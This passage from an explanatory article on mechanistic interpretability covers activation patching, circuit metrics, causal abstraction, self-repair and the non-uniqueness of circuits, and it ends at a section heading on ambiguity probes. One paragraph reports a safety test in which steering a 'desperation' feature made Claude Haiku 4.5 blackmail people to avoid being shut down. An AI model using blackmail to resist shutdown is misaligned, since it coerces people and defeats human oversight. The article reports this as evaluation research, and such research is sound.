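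None of these methods shows which information mattered. Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", and removing an attention head stops it from doing so. The head might process information about the landmark, the language of the prompt or the fact that a place name should come next.

### Patching in both directions

Patching can separate these possibilities because the researcher chooses how the two prompts differ. Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, and patching from an Italian translation finds those that deal with the language. It does not reveal how the model handles anything the two prompts share.

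Let the clean prompt ask for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and let the altered prompt ask the same about Oakland. The score is the logit of "Austin" minus the logit of "Sacramento". Say this logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt and −1 on the altered one. The researcher now runs the altered prompt again, inserts one activation saved from the clean run, and gets 2.5. The share of the effect that the patch restored is

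$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{altered}}{\text{clean} - \text{altered}} = \frac{2.5 - (-1)}{4 - (-1)} = \frac{3.5}{5} = 70\%$$

Denoising inserts an activation from the clean run into the altered run to test whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising inserts an activation from the altered run into the clean run to test whether the activation it replaces is necessary to maintain the behaviour. If inserting the Oakland activation into the Dallas run lowers the difference only from 4 to 3, the patch has removed 20% of the effect.

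The 70% and the 20% can both be right. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have a shortcut to "Austin" as well as the two-step route. If either route is enough by itself, noising one leaves the other working, so noising each in turn reveals neither route, while denoising each in turn reveals both. If the model needs two components together, noising either one disrupts the answer, but denoising only one doesn't restore it.

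Denoising can also miss earlier steps. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron turns the pair into "Prize". Restoring the neuron's output recovers the answer even if the head is not restored, because the saved value already includes the head's contribution. A high score late in the network may therefore mean only that the model has finished the computation by then.

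The choice of score matters too. Adding 2 to a logit might raise a word's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability, so Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit differences for exploring. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) found that the choice of score and how the prompt was altered could both change which components seemed important. It recommends replacing a word with a similar one rather than adding random noise, because noise may put the model in a state it never normally reaches.

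### Steering

Steering changes an activation $h$ to $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is a direction and $\alpha$ is a strength. This shows whether changing the activation along $v$ can control a behaviour. Ablation or patching is needed to test whether the model relies on $v$ without steering.

### Scoring a whole circuit

To test a circuit, researchers ablate many components at once. Let $m(X)$ be the average score, such as the logit difference, when only the components in $X$ work normally and mean ablation has replaced the rest. Write $M$ for the whole model, $C$ for the circuit, $M \setminus C$ for everything else and $\varnothing$ for no working components. Arora and colleagues use these definitions:

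$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Faithfulness measures whether a circuit is sufficient, and completeness measures whether it is necessary. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, confusingly, a completeness of 0. If the whole model scores 4, the circuit alone 3.6, the rest alone 1 and the fully ablated model 0, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.25. The rest of the model can therefore reach a quarter of the full score without the circuit, perhaps by a route the researcher missed.

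Minimality concerns whether every part of the circuit is needed. In a 2022 study of GPT-2 Small, Wang and others proposed a test that amounts to

$$\text{minimality}(v) = \max_{K \subseteq C \setminus \{v\}} \left| m(C \setminus K) - m(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) \right|$$

which should be large for every component $v$ in the circuit. It is a necessity test for single components. The set $K$ is there because removing $v$ alone may change nothing if another component does the same job, so the researcher removes the duplicates first. Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers typically don't claim to have found the smallest circuit. They suggest weighing size against performance: recovering 80% of the behaviour with 1% of the components is more impressive than 90% with 10%.

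Arora and colleagues reached near-perfect faithfulness and completeness on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B with about 200 neurons. They selected the neurons using 300 sentence pairs per task and tested them on 40 others.

These scores are averages, so errors can cancel out. A circuit that overshoots on half the prompts and undershoots on the rest could have a faithfulness of 1. Some components also push the output away from the right answer, and a circuit that omits them can look complete even when it is missing many of the helpful components. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) defines a useful second measure, circuit error, as the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

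### Exchanging the variables of a rule

A faithful circuit may still compute something other than the proposed rule. Causal abstraction tests the rule itself. It is the framework in which Geiger and colleagues define what it means to implement a rule.

Suppose a researcher thinks that certain directions in a middle layer hold $S$, the state in the two-step rule. They run a source prompt and save the activation along those directions. Then they run a base prompt with the saved values in place of its own. The rule's prediction comes from answering the base question with the source's state. The interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of $N$ such swaps in which the network agrees:

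$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\text{network}(b_i;\, S \leftarrow s_i) = \text{rule}(b_i;\, S \leftarrow s_i)\right]$$

Here $b_i$ is the base prompt, $s_i$ is the source prompt, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. In these four made-up swaps, each prompt asks for either the capital or the postal abbreviation of the state containing a city:

| Base | Source | Output if the directions hold the state | Output if they hold the final answer |
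|---|---|---|---|
| capital, Dallas | capital, Houston | Austin | Austin |
| capital, Dallas | capital, Oakland | Sacramento | Sacramento |
| capital, Dallas | abbreviation, Oakland | Sacramento | CA |
| abbreviation, Dallas | capital, Oakland | CA | Sacramento |

If the directions hold the final answer, the network matches the rule on the top two rows and fails on the other two, for an IIA of 50%. A researcher who had tried only the top two would have reported 100%. The Houston swap is especially weak evidence because the network would also match the rule if the directions did nothing. So, like behavioural tests, this test needs pairs that distinguish the rule from its rivals.

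A variable seldom lines up neatly with particular neurons, so researchers often learn where it is. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, looks for an invertible matrix $W$, usually a rotation, that puts the variable into a few coordinates. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, write the exchange as

$$\hat{h} = W^{-1}\left[(I - D)\, W h_{\text{base}} + D\, W h_{\text{source}}\right]$$

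where $D$ is a matrix of zeros and ones that picks out the coordinates for the variable. The model's weights stay fixed, while training adjusts $W$ to make the outputs after each exchange match the rule. The researcher then measures IIA on new pairs. They need to, because training has searched for a mapping that confirms the hypothesis.

### Can any rule fit any network?

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved, under five assumptions, that if the mapping can be any invertible function instead of a matrix, every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that solves it. They assumed that the set of possible inputs is countable, that each layer keeps enough information to identify the input, that some activation at each layer can produce any given output, that the algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers, and that the network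 gets the task right.

Roughly, the proof works because an unrestricted mapping can recover the whole input from an activation and compute whatever variable the algorithm needs. After an exchange, the mapping can produce an activation that leads to the output the algorithm requires. The perfect score therefore comes from the mapping and is not evidence of how the network normally gets its answers.

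Sutter and colleagues then trained such mappings, using small invertible neural networks. One task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The candidate algorithm has a variable for the order in which the names appear. The mappings reached near-perfect IIA on Pythia language models with random weights, which can't do the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer mapping scored almost perfectly throughout training. These experiments go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

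Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and even the conclusion that, in a minimal sense, such networks implement the algorithm, but they argue that few of these implementations explain anything. In their view, a good explanation should predict what the model will do on untried inputs, which requires a mapping that fits how the model works. This is a practical reason to restrict the mapping, for instance to rotations, and test it on new inputs. They cite work by Huang and others in which variables found with linear mappings helped to predict how models would perform on variants of a task, such as a price question that uses another currency.

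An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports the reply. A complex mapping passed on new sentences that used names from the training data, but the same kind of mapping failed when the names were new too. An ordinary held-out set therefore isn't a strong enough test.

A linear mapping will miss a variable that the model stores in a non-linear way. Researchers have found such variables in small recurrent networks, though Geiger and colleagues knew of none in a large pretrained language model. Even a linear mapping may learn part of the task itself. In some of Sutter and colleagues' tests, the IIA of linear mappings was higher than the model's own accuracy. A sensible control is to fit the same kind of mapping to a copy of the model with random weights. If the score is still high, the original score is not evidence about the trained model.

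### When other components compensate

Ablation can make an important component look unimportant. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer was knocked out, another increased its effect. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the compensation was about 70%, so a component that normally adds 1 to a logit would seem to add only 0.3. Researchers can't simply correct for this, because compensation varied greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeded the original effect in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024).

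Nobody ablates a model during training, so it seems odd that it would have backups. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) explain apparent repair without dedicated backups. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge statements true or false, and paired each statement with a version that had the opposite truth value. In every model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. Some later components already counteracted these neurons on ordinary runs. When they weakened the neurons' signal, the counteraction weakened too, which looks like repair.

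To show this, they varied the core signal gradually. Let $a$ be a core neuron's activation on a statement, $a'$ its activation on the paired statement, and $m$ their midpoint. Setting the neuron to a value $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}$$

A dose of 1 is the ordinary run, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 substitutes the value from the opposite statement. Contributions from later components changed roughly in a straight line between 1 and −1. A backup that switched on only when the signal disappeared would have shown a flat contribution and then a jump. Of the 81 later components that the core could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the core. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at two others fairly well.

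The formula also shows why zero ablation can mislead. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Setting it to zero on the true statement gives a dose of $2(2-0)/(1-3) = -2$, so the neuron's signal for "false" is stronger than it is on the false statement. On the false statement, the dose is +2, which doubles the signal the researcher wanted to remove. Setting the activation to the midpoint, 2, would remove the signal in both cases. Mean ablation comes close to doing this on average, but not for every pair.

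Ahmad and colleagues tested this mainly on one task, reading the answer from a single word. They also checked a known circuit in GPT-2 Small, where seven of the ten attention heads they could test followed the same pattern. It is unknown whether this pattern explains compensation in longer answers. A small effect from ablating one component is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use it. Ablating the suspected backups at the same time makes the test stronger.

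### When the model enters an abnormal state

Even patching with real activations can produce a combination that never occurs naturally. Grant and colleagues prove this with an example. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin, so that $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ are both natural. Patching the second coordinate of $(0, r)$ into $(r, 0)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the origin and therefore outside the disc.

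An abnormal activation does no harm if later layers ignore the abnormality. It is a serious problem if it switches on a pathway that ordinary inputs never use, and that pathway happens to give the predicted answer. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, deliberately built such cases by adding hidden pathways to four models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. They made sure that these pathways stayed inactive on every ordinary test prompt. They could then switch a pathway off to tell whether a successful intervention had depended on it.

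Measuring how far the changed activation is from normal ones didn't work as a safeguard. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures did worse than chance at picking out the false successes, which tended to look more normal than the real ones. DAS was especially vulnerable, because its training finds whichever route gives the predicted answer. When Liu and Chen trained DAS with the easier-to-detect kinds of planted pathway present, 81–100% of its successes on this task came mostly from those pathways. On GPT-2, penalising abnormal activity in later layers reduced that share from nearly all to under 5%.

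To estimate how often natural pathways cause problems, which planted pathways can't show, Liu and Chen reran successful interventions on unmodified models while keeping every later neuron within its normal range, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. For standard interventions, at most 0.8% of successes depended heavily on out-of-range activity. But when they barred a version of DAS from using the main signal, about 30% of its successes on subject–verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B looked suspicious. The low rates are only partly reassuring, because the check almost never caught planted pathways in which each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal.

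### When damage counts as success

A patch can score higher by breaking the model. In the Dallas example, the altered run had a logit difference of −1. If a patch damaged the model so badly that it no longer preferred either city, the difference would rise to 0, and the formula would give a score of 20% restored. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two answers separately, to see whether the right one became more likely or the wrong one became less likely.

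Steering has a similar problem, particularly at high strength. Grant and colleagues note that some experiments multiply features by as much as 15. If a researcher steers a model towards French and checks the replies with a language-identification program, a reply that only repeats "oui" would pass. A fair test also has to check that the text is coherent and answers the question. Steering equally hard in a random direction shows how much of the effect comes from disturbance alone, and trying several strengths shows whether the behaviour changes before the text becomes incoherent.

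### Predicting which features will steer

Many features that look relevant have no effect when researchers steer them. Anthropic researchers Goel, Kauvar and Turner reported in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (May 2026) that a feature's connections to later features can help predict whether steering it will have an effect.

Goel and colleagues asked a model for the colour of grass and found two active features that both seemed to mean "green". The features responded to similar text and promoted similar words, but suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. Their connections to other features explained the difference. The researchers ranked these connections by strength, adjusted for how often the connected features are active together. The feature that changed the answer when suppressed fed into features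 for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The other fed into features for the hexadecimal codes that programmers use for colours. This suggested that the second feature would matter if the question was about the code for green. When they suppressed it on that question, the answer changed from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

For a broader test, Anthropic collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, with only one in each group that steered the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group. A score of 0 means it always put the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5. It scored 0.457 when it saw only examples of text that activated each feature, 0.381 when it also saw the connections, and 0.355 when it also saw the words each feature promotes. The gain is modest, the test was small, and Anthropic presents the work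 as preliminary.

The method also helped in a safety test in which an AI assistant could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally refuses to do this. Among several features related to desperation, only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than describing it. When the researchers steered the model with each feature, only that one made it blackmail. Connections can narrow down the candidates, but researchers still have to run the intervention to test the prediction.

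## Whether the explanation found is the only one

More than one explanation can pass all of these tests. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the modelling assumptions allow only one value for it. Similarly, an explanation of a model is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the chosen standard of evidence. Behaviour alone is often not enough to identify one explanation, for example when two rules give the same answers on all the training data. Looking inside the model provides more evidence, but several explanations may still fit, even if we exclude unrestricted mappings, which can align any algorithm with any network.

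### Two circuits in a four-neuron network

The exclusive-or function, XOR, takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. This made-up network computes it with four neurons:

$$h_1 = \max(0, A-B), \quad h_2 = \max(0, B-A), \quad h_3 = \max(0, A+B), \quad h_4 = \max(0, A+B-1)$$

The output is $h_1 + h_2 + h_3 - 2h_4$, and the network answers 1 if this is above 0.5.

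| A, B | $h_1 + h_2$ | $h_3 - 2h_4$ | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network still gives the right answer every time when $h_3$ and $h_4$ are set to zero, and also when $h_1$ and $h_2$ are set to zero instead. It therefore contains two perfect circuits with no neuron in common. The first pair, $h_1$ and $h_2$, computes "A without B, or B without A", while the second computes "at least one, but not both". A researcher who stopped after finding the first pair would have a correct explanation of how the network can reach the answer, but would miss the second circuit.

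A single circuit can also be interpreted in several ways. In the second pair, $h_3$ is active when at least one input is 1, and $h_4$ when both are. The last step could compute either "$h_3$ and not $h_4$" or "exactly one of $h_3$ and $h_4$". These give different answers only when $h_4$ is active and $h_3$ isn't, which no input produces. A researcher can force this state by running the network on 0, 0 and patching in the value of $h_4$ from 1, 1. The output is then −2 and the answer is 0, which rules out "exactly one". But this test relies on a state that the network never enters on its own, and such tests can mislead.

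### Listing every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues tested whether explanations were unique in trained networks small enough to check exhaustively. Each network had two inputs and two hidden layers of two to five neurons, and learned logic functions such as XOR. The researchers used two searches. The first listed the circuits with zero error, then listed every way to interpret their neurons as logic gates that was consistent with their activations. The second started from a formula and looked for neurons that matched its steps under interchange interventions.

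In one XOR network with three neurons per hidden layer, the explanation failed to be unique at four points:

- 85 different circuits had zero error.
- Each circuit had about 536 readings on average.
- Both of the formulas that the researchers tried aligned perfectly with the network, with an interchange accuracy of 1.
- The formulas fitted equally well in different groups of neurons, with 159 perfect placements in all.

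No network had exactly one circuit reading, and larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700.

Some of these explanations are barely different. In an example network that Méloux and colleagues describe in full, four of the 56 possible XOR formulas aligned perfectly. These four form two pairs. The formulas within a pair are the same except that some of the 0s and 1s are swapped, so a neuron stands for "both" in one and "not both" in the other. The two pairs differ only in a redundant last check. Other differences are real. Two neurons in this network could each represent "at least one" with a perfect score. Another neuron was least active when both inputs were 1, more active when both were 0, and most active when exactly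 one was 1. It means "not both" or "exactly one", depending on where the researcher draws the line between low and high activity.

When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several functions at once, it had fewer explanations, but the number stopped falling after four functions. A language model performs far more than four functions, which might leave less room for alternative explanations, but it also has vastly more neurons. Several studies from 2026 tested what happens in practice.

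### Different circuits that do the same job

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Given A B C D, some unrelated words and then A B C again, the model should predict D. In each test, all the words came either from one of four bands, based on how common they were in the training data, or from a control mix. For each model and each of these five conditions, the researchers extracted a circuit from each of three data samples, giving 75 circuits. They used ACDC, a program that removes the connections between components (the edges) that barely affect the output.

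In the largest model, two circuits from different word-frequency bands shared on average 37% of their combined edges, compared with 38% for two circuits from the same band. Someone who extracted only one circuit per band could easily have mistaken the low overlap for evidence that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

To find out whether the differences mattered, Makou and colleagues tested each circuit on the other bands. They also added the edges found for a single band to those that appeared in all five conditions. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 on the others, so the "band-specific" edges helped the other bands almost as much. Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of a full circuit's accuracy in every model but the smallest. Swapping activations between bands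 also moved the answer at least 94% of the time in these models. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the swaps were near the end of the network, where the model may already have found the answer.

To check that the test doesn't always find circuits interchangeable, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from a memorised table after another. In six of these models, ablations had already confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The test can therefore detect two mechanisms when they exist, at least in small models.

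Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, deliberately searched for alternative circuits. GPT-2 had to complete sentences like the earlier one about Juana, Kristi and the mango, where the right answer is the name that appears only once. After finding one circuit for this task, they repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its edges. Two of the resulting circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both gave the right answer every time, but they shared only 96 edges. Twenty such circuits had 11 edges in common.

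Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has no privileged mechanism for the task. However, the circuits did have a working core, since those 11 edges alone gave the right name more than 90% of the time, and three of them were enough for 87%. When the researchers excluded these three, the search found no circuit with over 80% accuracy on the whole task. It found good circuits only after the researchers separated the sentences by the order of the names.

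One explanation is that the model handles the two kinds of sentence somewhat differently. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) argues for this possibility, reporting that circuits from variants of one task can perform poorly on each other's variants. It proposes grouping examples by how the model processes them before looking for circuits. Different circuits sometimes, but not always, mean different mechanisms, and testing each circuit on the other's inputs helps to tell whether they do.

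### Varying the analyst's choices

Makou and colleagues varied the inputs and kept the main method the same, whereas Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied the method. Mahale's motivation is the EU AI Act, which requires documentation of how high-risk systems work. That documentation is of little use if two competent analysts with the same model and tool would write contradictory accounts.

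Mahale used GPT-2 small and the same name-completion task as Chen and colleagues. The study varied seven choices: how to score edges, replace removed ones, corrupt the prompt, measure performance, set the circuit's size and word the prompt, and which random seed to use. Every option came from published code, and Mahale set the analysis plan in advance. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement about which layers mattered most and how widely the behaviour was spread over components.

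Two randomly chosen analyses produced different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement, from 41% of the analyses, was that the behaviour comes from early layers and many components. The next most common, from 28%, was that it comes from late layers and few components. Half of all pairs of circuits shared at most 4% of their edges.

If these circuits were just different descriptions of one mechanism, they ought to behave alike. Mahale checked how often two circuits were both right or both wrong on the same example, using Cohen's kappa to correct for chance:

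$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two circuits' mistakes were unrelated. If both circuits are right 90% of the time, $p_e$ is $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$, so agreeing on 82% of examples gives a kappa of 0. Mahale's circuits agreed on 60% of examples, with a kappa of 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable, and presents this as an answer to Makou and colleagues.

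### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the difference probably comes from the quality of the circuits. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges in Mahale's analysis, and a third of the circuits contained only ten of them. The smallest circuits were right 51% of the time on a task with two possible answers, which is about as accurate as random guessing. Two circuits with accuracy that low will not agree more often than chance, whatever the model does. By contrast, every circuit that Makou and colleagues extracted from the four larger models kept at least 80% of its model's accuracy.

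This can't be the whole explanation, because Mahale's kappa stayed below 0.05 even for large circuits with up to 95% accuracy. But kappa is a poor test of whether accurate circuits share a mechanism, because it depends entirely on whether their few mistakes fall on the same examples. Those mistakes may come from whatever each search happened to prune. Makou and colleagues' circuits also had a kappa near zero for pairs from the same band, and only 0.15–0.27 for pairs from different bands, although they worked almost equally well on one another's inputs. A low kappa therefore doesn't refute their claim.

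How much the circuits overlap also depends on the search objective. Chen and colleagues ran one search method with two objectives. When the circuit only had to favour the right name, the least similar pair shared 6% of their edges. When it had to match GPT-2's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, they shared 34%. Makou and colleagues used the stricter kind of objective throughout, while Mahale's grid mixed several objectives. A search through tens of thousands of edges for any subset that gives the right answer may also find a combination that the model doesn't normally rely on.

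The two studies also used different models and tasks, so they don't directly contradict each other. A fair comparison would run Makou and colleagues' transfer tests on circuits from Mahale's grid that perform well and are similar in size. Until someone does that, the safest reading is that circuits that perform well can differ in structure while doing the same job, and that defensible settings often produce circuits that don't perform well.

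Mahale's practical concern remains. Even with circuit size held fixed and left out of the statement, the layers named differed in 27% of pairs. That is lower than the 38% for random circuits of the same sizes, but still too high for a document meant to establish how a system works.

### Testing every subset of twelve neurons

Cammarata's essay on clean neurons includes a riddle about *The Lion King* that Qwen3-32B answers with "Scar". When Goodfire removed 18 neurons related to the film, the model answered "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons had little effect. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how much of such a group is necessary. Yavuz used groups of only 12 neurons, in smaller models, to be able to test all $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ subsets of each group.

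In the first study, Qwen3-0.6B chose between two options for a country's capital. Setting the 12 selected neurons to zero (zero ablation) cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The result carried over to new questions. However, replacing the selected neurons' values with those from other capital questions (resampled ablation) changed almost nothing. Their activations barely varied between questions, so zeroing them removed a constant signal that the answer depended on, and there was no sign that they held information about Paris in particular. By the usual standards, the zero ablation results alone would suggest that these neurons help the model find capitals, and the comparison with random neurons couldn't reveal the problem with that interpretation.

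The second study tested Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B on two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" Yavuz ran the first step as a separate question, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", and patched the resulting values into the two-step question. This made the models prefer the intermediate answer, here Simba, on 28 of 32 questions. Patching random neurons never had this effect. Part of the effect was disruption, since values from unrelated questions also weakened the right answer considerably.

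Changing a model's answer rarely required all 12 neurons. On the *Lion King* question, four were enough in Qwen, seven in Gemma and eight in Llama. On 17 of the 28 questions, two groups with no neurons in common could each change the answer alone.

These alternatives were more common when the model was less confident. Yavuz measures confidence by the margin, the logit difference between the right answer and the intermediate one. Yavuz found separate groups for 13 of the 15 questions with a margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a higher margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results and treats the pattern as exploratory.

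Simple arithmetic may explain this. Suppose each of 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5. If the margin is 2, any five neurons change the answer, and the 12 contain two separate groups of five. If the margin is 4, changing the answer takes nine neurons, so the 12 can't contain two separate groups, even though each neuron has the same effect as before. The real effects were unequal and only roughly additive, but the example shows why a group that looks unique on a confident answer may not be special, and why researchers should report the margin.

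### What an analyst can still claim

Often the analyst doesn't need to choose one explanation. If every circuit that passes the tests for the Dallas prompt goes through a representation of Texas, the analyst can claim that the model used the state without knowing which circuit is right, but would need to know that to claim it used one particular feature in layer 9. Only the alternatives that someone has looked for are covered, so the claim about Texas is stronger if a deliberate search like that of Chen and colleagues finds no exception.

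The part that the circuits share must also be specific to the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits in five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Circuits made of whole components were similar across examples of one task, but also across different tasks, because they consisted largely of the same MLPs. Circuits made of individual neurons differed between tasks, but also between examples of the same task. An analyst who finds a stable core should therefore run the same search on an unrelated task. If the core appears there too, it is weak evidence about the rule.

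Surviving explanations can also make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results. Someone who only wants to predict or control a model may not need to know which of several explanations is right, unless the explanations make different predictions for inputs the model will receive in use. As with competing rules, researchers can tell them apart by finding an input or intervention for which their predictions differ. In the four-neuron network, removing $h_1$ and $h_2$ would be enough to refute the claim that the network depends on them.

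Different circuits can support the same conclusion. Makou and colleagues repeated their analysis with another discovery method, whose circuits overlapped with the originals by only 28–60%. With both methods, circuits had no consistent advantage on their own band. This agreement is more convincing than several runs of one method, because two methods that select such different edges are unlikely to share the same error. The second method's circuits were much less accurate at the original sizes, but the result also held for larger, better ones.

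### What to report

Researchers should report how much a circuit varies between reruns, because even trivial changes can alter it. Chen and colleagues got different circuits from ACDC by changing the order in which it visited the attention heads within a layer, and from another method by changing the names in the prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, argue that researchers should treat a circuit as an estimate with an error margin. They recommend bootstrapping, which means drawing many new datasets from the original one, with repeats allowed, and running the whole search again on each. Bootstrapping measures only the effect of the sample, so researchers have to vary the method's settings separately to measure the effect of their own choices.

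Makou and colleagues recommend extracting the circuit at least three times and keeping the edges that appear in most of the extractions. They also warn that many studies score a circuit too generously by keeping all of a component's outgoing edges if the circuit includes any of them. In the largest Pythia model, scoring this way raised the accuracy of the shared core by 85 percentage points.

Mahale's flip rate summarises how much the conclusions vary. If $n_c$ of $N$ analyses reach conclusion $c$, the chance that two of them disagree is

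$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N-1)}$$

Suppose seven of ten analyses of the Dallas prompt find a route through the state and three don't. The majority is 70%, but two analyses picked at random would disagree 47% of the time ($F = 1 - (42 + 6)/90$). Mahale proposes accepting the most common conclusion only if its share of the analyses reaches a threshold set in advance. The loosest threshold in the study was 80%, so this conclusion would fall short. The share depends on which analyses were chosen and is not the probability that the conclusion is true. Settings that produce useless circuits also count as much as those that produce good ones, so analysts should set a minimum accuracy in advance too.

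Researchers should also decide on the range of settings, and how to translate a circuit into a claim, before the first run. Otherwise they can keep changing settings until the expected rule appears. For claims about groups of neurons, Yavuz recommends reporting the sizes of the subsets that are enough to change the answer. Yavuz also recommends testing random neurons and replacing the neurons' values with ones from other questions.

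Failed analyses also matter. In Mahale's study, 52% of the combinations that ran gave no circuit that met the size rule, and one of the seven scoring methods crashed every time. One performance measure lost 0.3% of its combinations and another lost 78%, so the first supplied about half of the surviving circuits instead of the planned quarter. A reader who saw only those circuits couldn't have known that the discarding rule had shaped the result.

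## Detecting ambiguous questions, contradictory facts and contradictory examples

In the tests described so far, the researcher already knows which rules or answers compete in the prompt. Someone monitoring a model in ordinary use doesn't, and the model often gives no warning. In *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), models recognised ambiguous questions when asked about the ambiguity, but rarely asked for clarification themselves. If a model's activations differ when an input supports more than one answer, a probe could flag those inputs instead.

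### Questions with a missing detail

Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) looked for such a difference in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*. They built pairs of ambiguous and clear questions from two datasets. In AmbigQA, "Who won MVP at the All-Star game 2018?" has a clearer version that names the NBA. In SituatedQA, the missing detail is a time or place. For example, adding "in Russia" makes "Who was the president in 1989?" clear.

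They ran the questions through Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, averaged the residual stream at layer 14 over all the tokens in each question, and trained probes on 400 questions of each kind. On 1,000 new questions of each kind, the probes were right 91–95% of the time for AmbigQA and 94–97% for SituatedQA. Three ways of prompting the models to flag ambiguity were right 47–60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

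Next, Zhang and colleagues ranked the thousands of numbers in the averaged vector by their weight in the probe, and added noise to the top few to see how many the probe depended on. The probe depended on one number for Mistral and Gemma, and three for Llama. They call these numbers ambiguity-encoding neurons, although they are coordinates of the residual stream, not MLP neurons. Probes that used only these coordinates still reached 89–92% on AmbigQA and 92–97% on SituatedQA. The same coordinates ranked highest for both datasets, and a probe trained on one dataset also worked on the other.

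To test whether the coordinates affect behaviour, they took 500 ambiguous questions per dataset that a model had answered directly. They steered the model towards its average state on questions it had declined to answer, and counted how often it now abstained. The figures for AmbigQA are:

| Model | Steering only the ambiguity-encoding coordinates | Steering all coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.0% | 62.8% |
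| Mistral 7B | 18.0% | 68.8% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.2% | 53.6% |

Steering the few coordinates in the opposite direction made the models answer 18–56% of the AmbigQA questions they had previously declined.

This is good evidence that the direction influences whether a model abstains, but weaker evidence that it represents ambiguity. The researchers computed the direction from two sets of questions, clear ones and ambiguous ones that the model had declined to answer, so it mixes ambiguity with declining. They also appended text to each prompt to reinforce the intended style of response. The language model that judged the replies counted "I do not have real-time information" as an abstention. Gemma named Iraq's current prime minister before steering, and afterwards replied that it had no access to real-time information. A model responding to ambiguity would ask which year or country the user meant.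 The steering comparison also lacked a control with random coordinates.

### What the "ambiguity neurons" may be measuring

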